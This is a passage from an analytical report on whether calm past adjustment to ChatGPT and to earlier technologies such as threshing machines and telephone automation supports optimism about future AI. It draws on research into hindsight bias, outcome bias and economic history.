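The effect may be even smaller for memories of AI, because Guilbault and colleagues found it was weaker for real events than for general-knowledge questions, and weaker for good or bad outcomes than for neutral ones. They also found that the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce the bias. Warning people about hindsight therefore doesn't seem to be enough, which is the main reason to consult records.

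### Misremembered forecasts

Forgetting one's own earlier uncertainty is a different error, and measuring it requires forecasts made before the outcome. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) used forecasts that Israeli students made before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. The students gave probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each visit, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months after the visits, the researchers asked them without warning to recall those probabilities. Just under 120 students answered both times.

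For events they believed had happened, about three quarters of the students tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they really had. The share was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks, and 84% after three to six months.

But an AI crisis is an event that did not happen, and the experiment's evidence about such events is much weaker. Only 57% of the students tended to recall giving lower probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had not happened, which could easily be chance. The share was 51% after the longer interval, so there was no sign that the error grew with time. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that people who feared an AI crisis in 2023 now remember fearing it less than they did.

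Fischhoff and Beyth suggested two explanations. People may pay less attention to reports that something did not happen, or the students may have remembered being surprised by how little came of Nixon's visits. The second explanation could well apply to AI, since a danger that newspapers discussed for months is memorable when it fails to appear.

The size of the error also depended on the original forecast. For events that had not happened, Fischhoff and Beyth fitted a line to the median recollections:

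remembered probability = 7 + 0.63 × original probability

A student who had given such an event a 50% chance would typically remember saying about 39%, but one who had said 20% would remember about 20%. If memories of AI follow the same pattern, people remember their strong fears as weaker than they were and their mild fears about accurately. Part of this effect may arise because imprecise memories tend to drift towards the average. But people can also describe a calm outcome as an event ("society adapted"), and the evidence of distortion is much stronger for events.

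The students also forgot how often they had been surprised. By their own account, 10% of the events they had given no chance did happen. But of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance, hardly any had happened. People who remember so few surprises have little reason to prepare for more. Half a century later, Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) described the extreme case as "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

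Memory can also exaggerate danger. In *Historical narratives about the COVID-19 pandemic are motivationally biased* (2023), Sprengholz and colleagues report four studies of how 10,776 people in 11 countries remembered the pandemic. In Germany, they could compare what people recalled in late 2022 with what the same people had said in 2020 or early 2021. Vaccinated people tended to overestimate their earlier perceived risk of infection, and unvaccinated people tended to underestimate theirs. The distortions were larger among people who identified strongly with their vaccination status. Telling people about common memory errors or offering small payments for accuracy did not reduce the distortions, but large payments reduced them somewhat.

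So people's memories of AI could be wrong in either direction. An enthusiast may remember early 2023 as calmer than it was, and someone who has since begun advocating regulation may remember it as more frightening. Neither memory is reliable evidence of how well society coped.

### Rosy recollection

Unpleasant feelings can fade from memory. *Temporal Adjustments in the Evaluation of Events* (Mitchell, Thompson and colleagues, 1997) reported three studies in which people expected personal events to be better than they found them at the time, and also remembered them as better. People had more negative thoughts during the event, partly because of distractions and disappointment, but within days they judged it much more favourably. One group spent three weeks cycling in California and a month later recalled more enjoyment than they had reported on the road, according to Psychology in Action's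 *Seeing the World Through a Rosy-Colored Lens*.

This evidence applies poorly to technological change, because the cyclists had chosen their trip, while nobody chooses to be defrauded or to find that firms have stopped hiring beginners. A simpler explanation for people remembering the arrival of chat assistants as painless is that it was painless for most of them, so they have no bad experience to forget. Their memories may be accurate and still be almost no evidence of what happened to translators or to the parents who sued OpenAI.

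### From memory to confidence about the future

Hindsight strengthens the argument from past absorption only if it affects what people expect next. The best evidence that it does is the second study by Chen and colleagues, which repeated a 1977 experiment by Slovic and Fischhoff. In the original, some participants learned how the first trial of a scientific study had turned out, while others only imagined that result. Both groups then judged how likely further trials were to repeat it. Those who believed the result was real were more confident that it would happen again. The new version had 608 participants, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* records the effect as d = 0.40.

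Expecting the next AI advance to go like the last is close to this. The first case has the same logical relation to the later ones whether we imagine it or know it happened, but knowing that it happened seems to make people more confident.

Psychologists had long assumed that hindsight bias makes people more confident in their later judgments, but Silverstein (2025), in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*, knew of no direct evidence that it does. He trained 842 online participants on an unfamiliar mathematical task and then measured their confidence on new problems. People trained with hindsight were more confident than people who chose without feedback, but no more confident than people who chose first and then learned whether they were right. The difference seems to have arisen because confidence fell in the group without feedback, rather than because hindsight raised it.

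If this applies more widely, hindsight misleads people because they never experienced being unsure. Someone who first heard of ChatGPT when it was already ordinary never had to wonder in December 2022 what it would do to schools. They may then be more confident about the next system than anyone was about ChatGPT at the time.

None of these experiments were about AI, so applying their results to memories of ChatGPT is an extrapolation. A direct test would ask people who answered surveys about AI in early 2023 to recall their answers now. Repeated polls of different people can at least show the public mood at the time. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life in December 2022. By August 2023 the share was 52%, and in June 2025 it was still 50%. People got used to chat assistants in those years, but about half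 of Americans remained uneasy about AI, and a summary that mentions only the first fact is misleading.

### ChatGPT's first ten months

A person who remembers ChatGPT's arrival as uneventful can compare that memory with six disputes from its first ten months.

| Date | What happened | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, temporarily banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many looked right and were wrong. | The ban stayed. In June 2023 volunteer moderators went on strike when the company restricted their power to enforce it. |
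| Early January 2023 | New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. | The schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy in May. |
| 20 February 2023 | *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine, stopped accepting stories after receiving about 500 machine-written ones that month. | It reopened in March. |
| 22 March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. | More than 30,000 people signed. The leading laboratories did not stop. |
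| 31 March 2023 | Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. | OpenAI restored it on 28 April with clearer privacy information, a way to object to the use of one's data, and an age check. |
| 2 May 2023 | About 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike, with limits on AI among their demands. | The strike ended on 27 September with a contract that restricted how studios could use AI. |

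OpenAI said in November 2025 that not much about the world had changed. That is defensible if "the world" means society's essential functions, since none of these disputes stopped any of them. Most of the disputes belong at level 1 on the scale used for the record of chat assistants.

The summary leaves out the work people did to keep things calm. Moderators removed plausible nonsense for months without pay. Neil Clarke, who edits *Clarkesworld*, had to identify hundreds of fake stories from people hoping to earn a little money, which took time he could have spent on real writers. The screenwriters went without pay for 148 days. AI was one cause of their strike, along with streaming pay and the number of writers on each show, so only part of their lost income can be attributed to AI.

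This record strengthens the argument from past absorption in one respect, because it includes an example of successful adaptation. When talks began, the studios offered the writers little more than annual meetings about technology. Under the final contract, studios can't credit AI as a writer or require writers to use it, and they must tell writers when material they hand over came from AI. The writers won these terms before studios had replaced many of them. People who remember past advances as smooth forget successes like this as well as the costs, so correcting their memory does not always weaken the case for optimism.

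Still, a dispute can end without anybody fixing the problem. New York lifted its block, which had never applied to students' phones or home computers, but teachers still had no dependable way to tell who had written an essay. At Stack Overflow, the ban dealt with bad answers but could not stop programmers from taking their questions to ChatGPT instead. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) estimated in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* that activity on the site fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar sites that ChatGPT affected less. These programmers probably got faster help, but their questions and answers no longer became a public resource.

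The pause letter differs from the other cases because it concerned systems that did not yet exist. The signatories asked for a six-month pause to develop safety rules and raised questions about losing jobs and human control, but they gave no date for a catastrophe. People who remember the letter as a prediction of disaster within six months will count it as a false alarm. Calm in late 2023 doesn't refute it, though we can fairly criticise it for being impractical or for failing to say what would end the pause.

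Contemporary records correct errors of memory, but they have their own bias towards alarm. Reporters write about schools that ban a product, not about schools where nothing happened, and anyone can make ten months look turbulent by listing six disputes. By early 2023 ChatGPT already had tens of millions of users, most of whom caused no trouble. These records are best for establishing that particular problems arose and what people did about them. To learn how common the problems were, we need surveys and counts like those used to rate each domain.

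### The GPT-2 dispute

The dispute over GPT-2 is open to outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its results instead of by what was known at the time. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the text generator but released only the smallest of four versions, citing concerns about misuse. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

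In 2025 OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributed the company's caution over GPT-2 to an outdated view. OpenAI wrote that it used to imagine AGI arriving in a single sudden step, and that the way to practise for this was to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". It now expected continuous progress, in which developers learn from releasing each system how to make the next one safe.

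Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed iterative deployment, and that many safety experts had welcomed the caution given what people knew then. In his posts on X, he granted that an immediate release would probably have been fine, but he denied that this made it a responsible choice at the time or that the caution had been out of proportion.

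The documents from 2019 support Brundage's account of the motive. OpenAI's announcement listed misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing as possible misuses. None of these depends on AGI arriving suddenly. The company also called its decision an experiment, admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. That looks much more like the policy OpenAI now favours than like preparation for AGI's sudden arrival.

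Even the 2025 document needs a date, because OpenAI seems to have revised it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quoted a version in which the caution was "disproportionate" and OpenAI "didn't release the model". OpenAI's page now has "outsized" and "initially didn't release". By adding "initially", OpenAI concedes part of Brundage's point, because it acknowledges that it held the model back only for a time.

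Whether the caution was excessive is a separate question from what motivated it. Suppose that an immediate release had a probability p of causing serious harm that a delay would prevent. If L is the size of that harm and C is the cost of delaying, the delay was worthwhile when:

p × L > C

If the probability of harm, p, is 5%, the delay makes sense if the harm would be more than 20 times as bad as the delay. This doesn't depend on the actual outcome. In 19 cases out of 20, an immediate release would have been harmless, and someone looking back would find the delay silly even if it was the right decision.

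Experiments suggest that people judge decisions partly by how they turn out. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students 15 medical cases and had them rate the decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician performed a heart operation with an 8% risk of death. The students rated the decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician knew the same things in both versions. Across all matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome, and found effects of d = 0.77 to 1.1. Among participants who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the effect was still 0.64, though this estimate is imprecise.

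A related finding by Baron and Hershey fits the GPT-2 case better. When people evaluated choices between gambles, they thought less of a decision if the option not taken would have turned out well. OpenAI decided against releasing everything in February 2019, and in retrospect a full release looks harmless. By this mechanism, evidence that a risk was small makes the people who took precautions against it look worse.

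Mowshowitz made a similar point, writing that the concerns "look silly now, but that's hindsight". He added that developers release in stages to find out whether a fear is justified while they can still turn the model off. This is only partly true of GPT-2, because OpenAI published the models for anyone to download and could not withdraw a version after releasing it. It could only watch how people used the smaller versions before deciding whether to release the larger ones.

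Some criticisms of OpenAI don't rely on hindsight. Researchers complained immediately that they couldn't check claims about a model they didn't have, and that talk of danger was good publicity. Others doubted that secrecy would last, and in August 2019 two graduates of Brown University released their own version of the full model, made using about $50,000 worth of computing. If OpenAI could have foreseen that, it should have expected the delay to prevent only a few months of misuse, which lowers p in the inequality. This is a better reason to call the caution excessive than the fact that nothing happened.

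The quiet outcome is still some evidence about later models. Baron and Hershey explained this with a deck of cards. If we don't know how many of the cards are red, drawing some teaches us about the next draw, but it doesn't change whether an earlier bet was sensible. Nobody in 2019 knew how people would use a fluent text generator, so the calm that followed was a good reason to worry less about similar models, but a weaker reason to stop worrying about much better ones. The spam OpenAI had warned of in 2019 did reach *Clarkesworld* four years later, after a more capable and far more convenient system had become available. The warning was early rather than wrong, but a reader who checked it only at the end of 2019 would have marked it as false.

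### Working from the record

The first step in checking a claim that some transition went smoothly is to date each source. A document from before the outcome shows what people feared or expected, while one from afterwards may already contain hindsight bias. Researchers have found this bias even in Wikipedia articles, so reference works need the same check. Where a page has changed, a reader can compare the versions.

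The next step is to recover the forecasts in their original wording, including the event, the deadline and any probability. Forecasts often become bolder as people repeat them. In March 2023, economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. A person who remembers this as a prediction that 300 million people would soon be unemployed will think it failed. But the economists were estimating how much work AI might eventually do, and they expected it to complement more jobs than it replaced. Their estimate may be wrong, but low unemployment in 2024 doesn't show that it is.

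The next step is to list the harms, who bore them, and what it took to repair them. It helps to look for people a general summary would leave out, such as volunteers, and to check whether someone solved each problem or people just stopped complaining about it. The list should also include benefits, or it will be as one-sided as the memory it replaces.

The last check is how the outcome could have differed. On 20 March 2023, a software fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed the payment details of a small share of subscribers. Italy's regulator cited the breach in its order eleven days later. The damage was limited, but a similar fault today would be hard to call minor if it exposed whole conversations, because far more people use ChatGPT and many discuss their health or their marriages with it. The dates alone can't establish why the harm stayed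 small. It may have been luck (a near miss), or the result of precautions that later seem unnecessary (the preparedness paradox).

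## Checking the older precedents: industrialisation, telephone exchanges and technology panics

Chat assistants have been in general use for only a few years, so people who expect society to cope with AI often also point to older technologies. Altman, for example, cites the change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution. Living standards eventually rose greatly, which is mainly what most people know about that period, but economic historians have found that the rise came too late for many workers.

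### Engels' pause

In 1845 Friedrich Engels described an England whose industrialists grew rich while its workers stayed poor. In *Engels' pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen checked this description by comparing Britain's output per worker with its real wage, or what a worker's pay could buy.

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | +46% | +12% |
| 1840–1900 | +90% | +123% |

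Real wages grew by about 0.2% a year before 1840 and 1.3% a year afterwards. Wages did not grow at all between 1800 and 1830, when the famous inventions were raising productivity. A person who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 when wages began to keep pace with output.

Allen took his output estimates from Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley. His wage figures came from Charles Feinstein, who had divided manual workers' average earnings by a cost-of-living index. Allen raised Feinstein's series by a constant 14% to include salaried and self-employed people, which changes the level of wages but not their growth rate.

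He explained the pause with a model of economic growth. New technology increased the demand for machines and buildings, and because these were scarce, the profit rate rose from about 10% in the late 18th century to over 20% by the middle of the 19th. In the model, only people with income from property save, so higher profits paid for more investment. Once there was enough capital for the new technology, wages rose in line with productivity. On this account, the delay in wage growth was a result of industrialisation itself. Other historians blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, the pause was partly bad luck, and we can infer less from it about the effects of other technologies.

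Not everyone accepts that there was a pause. Gregory Clark has argued that wages grew faster, and output more slowly, than in the series Allen used, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen considered Clark's wage and output series and found neither a convincing improvement.

Crafts has raised a different objection. He agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker, but he finds that labour's share of national income changed little. Both can be true, because the share depends on the prices of what workers produce, not of what they buy:

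labour's share = (wage ÷ price of output) ÷ output per worker

If food prices and rents rise faster than the price of output as a whole, workers can receive the same share of national income and still fall behind in what they can buy. Allen's own figures are partly consistent with this view. Labour's share fell from about 60% to about 50% when he measured it in constant prices, but only from 50% to 45% between 1801 and 1841 when he used each year's prices. Allen and Crafts disagree about whether capitalists gained at workers' expense, but only Clark's figures would show that workers' living standards rose quickly.

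Averages also obscure what happened to people whose trades disappeared. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) reviews the research on them. Factories wiped out the workshops of handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815. Factory wages rose, but the incomes of most home workers fell. The transition took roughly one generation. The weavers' children could work in the mills, and some could become engineers or telegraph operators, jobs that economists of the time had not foreseen. Society adapted largely by bringing up new workers to do different jobs.

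### The Swing riots

The social order survived the weavers' decline, but farm machinery helped to cause the largest wave of unrest in English history. Threshing separates grain from its husks, and labourers used to do it by hand through the winter, when it could provide up to half their income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786, and farmers adopted it more quickly after 1810 as it became cheaper and more reliable. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

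In August 1830 labourers in Kent began the Captain Swing riots, named after the invented leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities, in 45 counties. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, although most were not carried out. This is level 3 on the scale used above for chat assistants.

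Mokyr and his co-authors thought that historians had exaggerated the role of machines, since the rioters were at least as angry about cheap Irish labour. Five years later, Caprettini and Voth's *Rage against the Machines* (2020) tested this view with data on 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and agricultural surveys to locate threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with machines and 13.6% of those without.

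That comparison alone can't show that machines caused the riots. Parishes with machines may have differed in other ways, and farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying one. Caprettini and Voth therefore used the soil as a natural experiment. Wheat was the only crop that early machines could thresh profitably, and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. Clay soil should therefore have reduced the number of machines without affecting riots in any other way. In support of this, parishes with more clay had not been noticeably calmer before 1830. The estimated effect of one machine is a ratio of two differences between parishes that were all clay and parishes that had none:

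(difference in riots) ÷ (difference in machines) = (−0.214) ÷ (−0.033) ≈ 6.5

Taken literally, the estimate implies that each additional machine led to 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is hard to believe, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. It is probably too high because the sources missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had advertised machines in only 36 of them. If each recorded machine stands for about nine real ones, the effect of a real machine is closer to 6.5 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.7 riots. This correction is rough, but it suggests that Caprettini and Voth's evidence that machines caused unrest is stronger than their estimate of how much they caused.

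They also found that the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns. They call this evidence tentative because it relies on the simple comparison rather than the one based on soil. The finding is plausible, though, because labourers who could find work in a nearby town had less reason to riot.

The riots began 44 years after Meikle's invention and about 20 years after adoption sped up, so landowners and magistrates had plenty of time to notice that labourers were losing their winter income. Gradual change isn't always enough, because those with the power to respond may not use the time it gives them.

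### Telephone operators

The automation of American telephone exchanges is better documented and caused no comparable unrest. In 1920 operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, a job that employed about 2% of working women and 4% of those who were young, white and American-born. Over the next two decades AT&T, the dominant telephone company, equipped more than half of its network with mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves.

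AT&T's local companies switched to dialling one exchange at a time, and similar places often switched years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used such differences to estimate what happened to existing operators and to the young women who came after them. They concentrated on cities with no more than 100,000 people, which usually switched all at once. The number of young operators in these cities fell by 50% to 80% almost immediately.

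The existing operators were difficult to follow because most women changed their surnames when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next using family trees that amateur genealogists had put online. They measured the gap between each operator and working women of similar age and background in her neighbourhood, then compared that gap between cities that had switched and cities that hadn't.

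Operators in cities that switched were about 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators ten years later. Most operators left within a decade anyway, so this was a third of those who would otherwise have stayed. Women who were over 25 at the start were affected most. They were 12 to 14 points less likely to still be operators and about 7 points less likely to be working at all. So roughly half of the older women who lost a lasting job as an operator had no job of any kind ten years later. Among the operators who were still working, those from cities that had switched were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations.

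The 7-point figure is imprecise, with a plausible range of about 2.5 to 11 points. The census data also don't show whether a woman who had stopped working wanted a job. But a smaller survey from the time supports the general picture. In 1933 the US Women's Bureau reported on 78 displaced operators in two cities, of whom 51 had found work a year later, 18 of them with the telephone company. Many had been unemployed in between and were earning less.

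Young women who entered the labour market after the switch did much better. Their employment rate did not fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and restaurant workers. Wage data are limited, but Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that pay had dropped. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for the available workers. *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers* notes that people at the time wrongly feared that opportunities for young women had gone for good.

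The automation of telephone exchanges is the best historical evidence that a local economy can adjust to automation within years rather than generations. It also shows that a society can adapt while many of the people displaced do not recover. A national employment rate for young women would not have revealed the harm, because the women harmed were older and already working as operators.

Three features of the case made adjustment easier. Operators were a small share of the workforce. Turnover reached 40% a year, so the company could cut many jobs by not replacing people who left. And demand for office workers was growing. But in cities dominated by manufacturing or hit hard by the Depression, job losses seem to have outweighed job creation. The method, like the Danish comparison of chatbot users with non-users, would miss any effect that reached every city at once.

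The pattern is also the reverse of the one in recent American payroll data, where young people seeking work in AI-exposed occupations have lost ground and workers already in them mostly have not. Today's young people may find new kinds of work, but the young women who would once have become operators found theirs largely in offices, and office work is now among the work most exposed to AI.

### Alarms that proved exaggerated

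The case for optimism rests on a long list of wrong predictions. In 1821 the economist David Ricardo reversed his earlier view and argued that machinery could make part of the population redundant. Mokyr and colleagues conclude that unemployment caused by machines never became a large-scale problem during the Industrial Revolution. Workers' leaders complained about long hours in the mills, which is hard to reconcile with a shortage of work. By the late 19th century most economists had stopped discussing the question.

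The fear returned in the 1930s and again in the 1990s. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who thought that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's labour force might be enough to produce everything people needed. Thirty years later, that prediction has proved badly wrong. People in rich countries do work far less than they used to, but by choice. Their average working year fell from about 2,950 hours in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, while living standards rose enormously. Stopping industrialisation to protect the weavers would have deprived the weavers' descendants of these gains.

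Mokyr and colleagues also explain why the fears of mass unemployment were wrong. Early machines replaced human strength and dexterity but could not read, compare or make decisions. They increased demand for mechanics, supervisors and accountants, and new products created new industries. This explanation matters more for AI than the number of failed predictions, because AI is taking over some of the abilities earlier machines lacked. In 2015, Mokyr and colleagues found it "frighteningly plausible" that large parts of the labour market would be dislocated this time.

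Mokyr and colleagues still thought permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely. Their main reason was comparative advantage, the principle that people can usefully specialise in whatever they do least badly relative to machines, even if machines do everything better. They accepted that the principle does not guarantee that such work will pay enough to live on, and suggested that governments may have to supplement some workers' wages.

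Many other alarms have been about children and morals rather than jobs. The psychologist Amy Orben traced a series of them in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (2020), including worries about novels, radio and smartphones. In 1941, for example, an American paediatrician reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben describes a cycle in which the public worries about a new technology, politicians turn to scientists for answers, and the scientists start almost from nothing because they have no theory to carry over from the previous technology. Attention then shifts to a newer technology before they have reached useful conclusions.

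Orben thinks the cycle wastes research and delays the policies that would help people benefit from new technology, although others often cite this history to show that worries about technology are groundless. If she is right, some panics ended because the public lost interest, not because anyone had shown that the technology was safe. The history does show that widespread alarm is poor evidence of danger, since many things that caused similar alarm turned out to be fairly harmless.

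Lists of past panics also contain few justified alarms, because people call an alarm a panic once they believe it was mistaken. In 1925 American public-health experts warned that adding lead to petrol would slowly poison the public. They were right, but the United States did not finish removing lead from fuel for road vehicles until 1996. A fair test would take every serious warning made in a given period and count how many came true.

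Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, makes a more careful case for optimism in *Muddling Through* (2014). He argues that people typically resist a new technology, then gradually adapt to it and finally take it for granted. One of his examples is the portable camera. In 1890 two Boston lawyers, Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, called for a legal right to privacy, partly because of photographs taken without consent. People still bought cameras in huge numbers and worked out manners for using them. His main point is that people learn to cope by trying things and making mistakes, so a government that bans a technology until someone proves it safe also prevents this learning.

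Thierer is right that precaution can keep useful inventions from the public, and that this loss is easy to overlook because nobody sees the benefits they would have brought. But people adapted to cameras through law as well as manners. In 1903, 15 years after Kodak introduced its first camera, New York made it illegal to use a person's picture in advertising without consent. A photograph taken without permission also usually does limited harm, which leaves time to learn. Thierer himself allows for precaution where a harm would be immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. His argument therefore supports relaxed rules for ordinary AI products much better than it supports confidence about AI systems that could cause harm on that scale.

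### How long each adjustment took

| Change | Time to adjust |
|---|---|
| British industrialisation | About 60 years before average real wages kept pace with output, on Allen's figures |
| Decline of handloom weaving | About one generation |
| Threshing machines | Riots about 20 years after adoption sped up; nobody has measured when the labourers recovered |
| Telephone exchanges, later entrants | No fall in employment at the censuses taken after the switch |
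| Telephone exchanges, operators over 25 | Still less likely to be working up to ten years later |

Over several generations, these precedents strongly support the expectation that people will find new work and become richer. Within a single working life the evidence is mixed. The young women who came after the telephone operators are a real example of fast adjustment, but AT&T needed almost 60 years to convert its whole network, and the change affected one occupation. (Whether AI will spread as slowly is a question about its speed, which these cases can't answer.)

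In 1767 the economist James Steuart wrote that machines would normally put people out of work only if they were introduced very suddenly, and that even then the harm would be temporary. Nothing in the table contradicts this for society as a whole, although the harm could outlast the careers of the people who suffered it. But none of the changes in the table reached most occupations within a few years, so they don't show how people cope with sudden change.

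## Finding out why a transition passed without crisis

A new technology can arrive without a crisis for at least four reasons. People may adapt by noticing the problems it causes and repairing them. The technology may reach too few workplaces and institutions to cause much trouble. People may prevent the harm before it happens, or they may be lucky. Only adaptation directly supports the argument that society can absorb the next advances because it absorbed past ones. All four lead to the same outcome, so we need other evidence to tell them apart.

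| Explanation | Evidence that would point to it | What it implies for the next advance |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptability | Harm appears, people fix the cause, and the harm falls while use keeps growing | Society will probably cope if repairs keep pace with new problems |
| Low exposure | Trouble is concentrated in the few places where use is heavy | The calm may end as use spreads or deepens |
| Protective work | Similar systems without the protection fail | The calm will last if somebody does the work again |
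| Luck | Serious harm would have followed if some chance detail had been different | There is no reason to expect the same result |

Several explanations can apply to one event. In the ChatGPT data breach of March 2023, for example, OpenAI made a quick repair by taking the service offline the same day, but it was also lucky that the fault did not expose full card numbers.

### Repairs that worked

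Email spam is a good example of adaptability. By the late 2000s spam made up most of the world's email, yet people used email more than ever, because filters kept most of the spam out of their inboxes. The problem was obvious, and engineers built a remedy that kept working as email use grew. Low exposure can't explain that outcome, and luck is unlikely to explain filtering that worked billions of times a day.

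It also helps to compare places that responded to a problem with places that didn't. If both avoided a crisis, the response probably wasn't the reason.

Chat assistants have prompted some remedies, such as the screenwriters' contract and the changes OpenAI made to satisfy Italy's regulator, but few people have measured whether such remedies reduced harm. Adapting also requires getting remedies into use, and some haven't reached most of the people who need them. For example, few students use chatbots that give hints instead of answers.

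### How far AI has spread

Exposure to chat assistants is high, measured by the number of users. OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users of ChatGPT in February 2026, or about one person in nine worldwide. According to TechSpot's *We've all been too ambitious* (2026), 49% of American adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier.

Businesses have been slower to adopt AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026. A government paper described by TechInformed gave a figure of just over 21% for the second quarter.

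These figures are easy to misread next to older ones because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the survey used to ask whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services" and now asks about "any of its business functions". An accounting firm that used AI only in marketing could count under the new wording but not the old. The reported rate rose from around 9% in mid-2025 to around 18% at the end of the year, but much of that increase may come from the new wording. For this reason, Dror Poleg, who charts the survey, shows the two versions as separate series. Use was already growing quickly before the change. Jeffrey Allen calculated in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) that the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

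Counting firms also understates how many people work in places that use AI, because large firms are more likely to use it. A Census working paper, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. In another survey, reported by Allen, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work. The surveys differ in method, but one plausible reason for the gap is that many employees use chatbots their employers haven't adopted.

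None of these numbers measures how much AI does for its users. A firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or asked a chatbot to draft one advertisement. The available evidence suggests that most use has been shallow. OpenAI researchers and outside economists found in 2025 that about 70% of consumer ChatGPT messages had nothing to do with work. Chatbots saved Danish workers very little time. So although many people use AI, it has changed little of what most organisations do.

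If low exposure explains the calm, trouble should appear first where use is heaviest. The American payroll data fit this pattern, since the shortfall in young people's employment is concentrated in exposed occupations and has been growing. The Danish comparison of workplaces points the other way, but its data stop in 2024, when even workers whose employers encouraged chatbots were not very exposed.

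### Altman on inertia

Altman now gives a similar explanation. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected "much more disruption" very soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). He had thought software businesses would be vulnerable much sooner, and that organisations would reinvent their work almost as fast as the models improved. But organisations first had to change their software, budgets and compliance procedures. In a passage quoted by TechSpot, he said people also kept buying from the same companies and using their tools in the same way.

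In May he had said he was glad to have been wrong about entry-level office jobs, where he had expected AI to have a larger effect by then, according to Patria.cz's *Altman zmírňuje obavy z dopadu AI na pracovní trh*, a Czech report drawing on Reuters. He thought OpenAI had predicted the technology fairly well but misjudged its social and economic consequences.

These admissions give the argument from past absorption some support, because a well-informed person predicted disruption that did not come, which is a reason to trust similar predictions less. But Altman explains his mistake by saying that the economy changed less than he expected, not that it changed a great deal and people coped. If he is right, inertia has mostly delayed the changes that would test how well society can adapt.

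The longer firms put off adopting AI while the models improve, the bigger the change when they finally adopt it. Suppose we measure exposure by multiplying the share of work that AI has reached by its capability there. If AI has reached 20% of work and its capability is 1, exposure is 0.2. If it later reaches 60% of work with a capability of 4, exposure is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, which is 12 times as high. The fact that institutions coped with an exposure of 0.2 is weak evidence that they could cope with 2.4.

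Altman said inertia would make the transition "smoother and slower", and he was grateful for it. He has a point, because inertia may last beyond the early years. Compliance checks, long contracts and cautious managers will slow down the next system too. Slow adopters can also learn from the mistakes of fast ones. If a handful of hospitals discover that an AI system misreads certain scans, the others can avoid buying it until somebody fixes the fault. On this view, inertia is one of the ways society copes, and it deserves some of the credit for transitions that passed without crisis.

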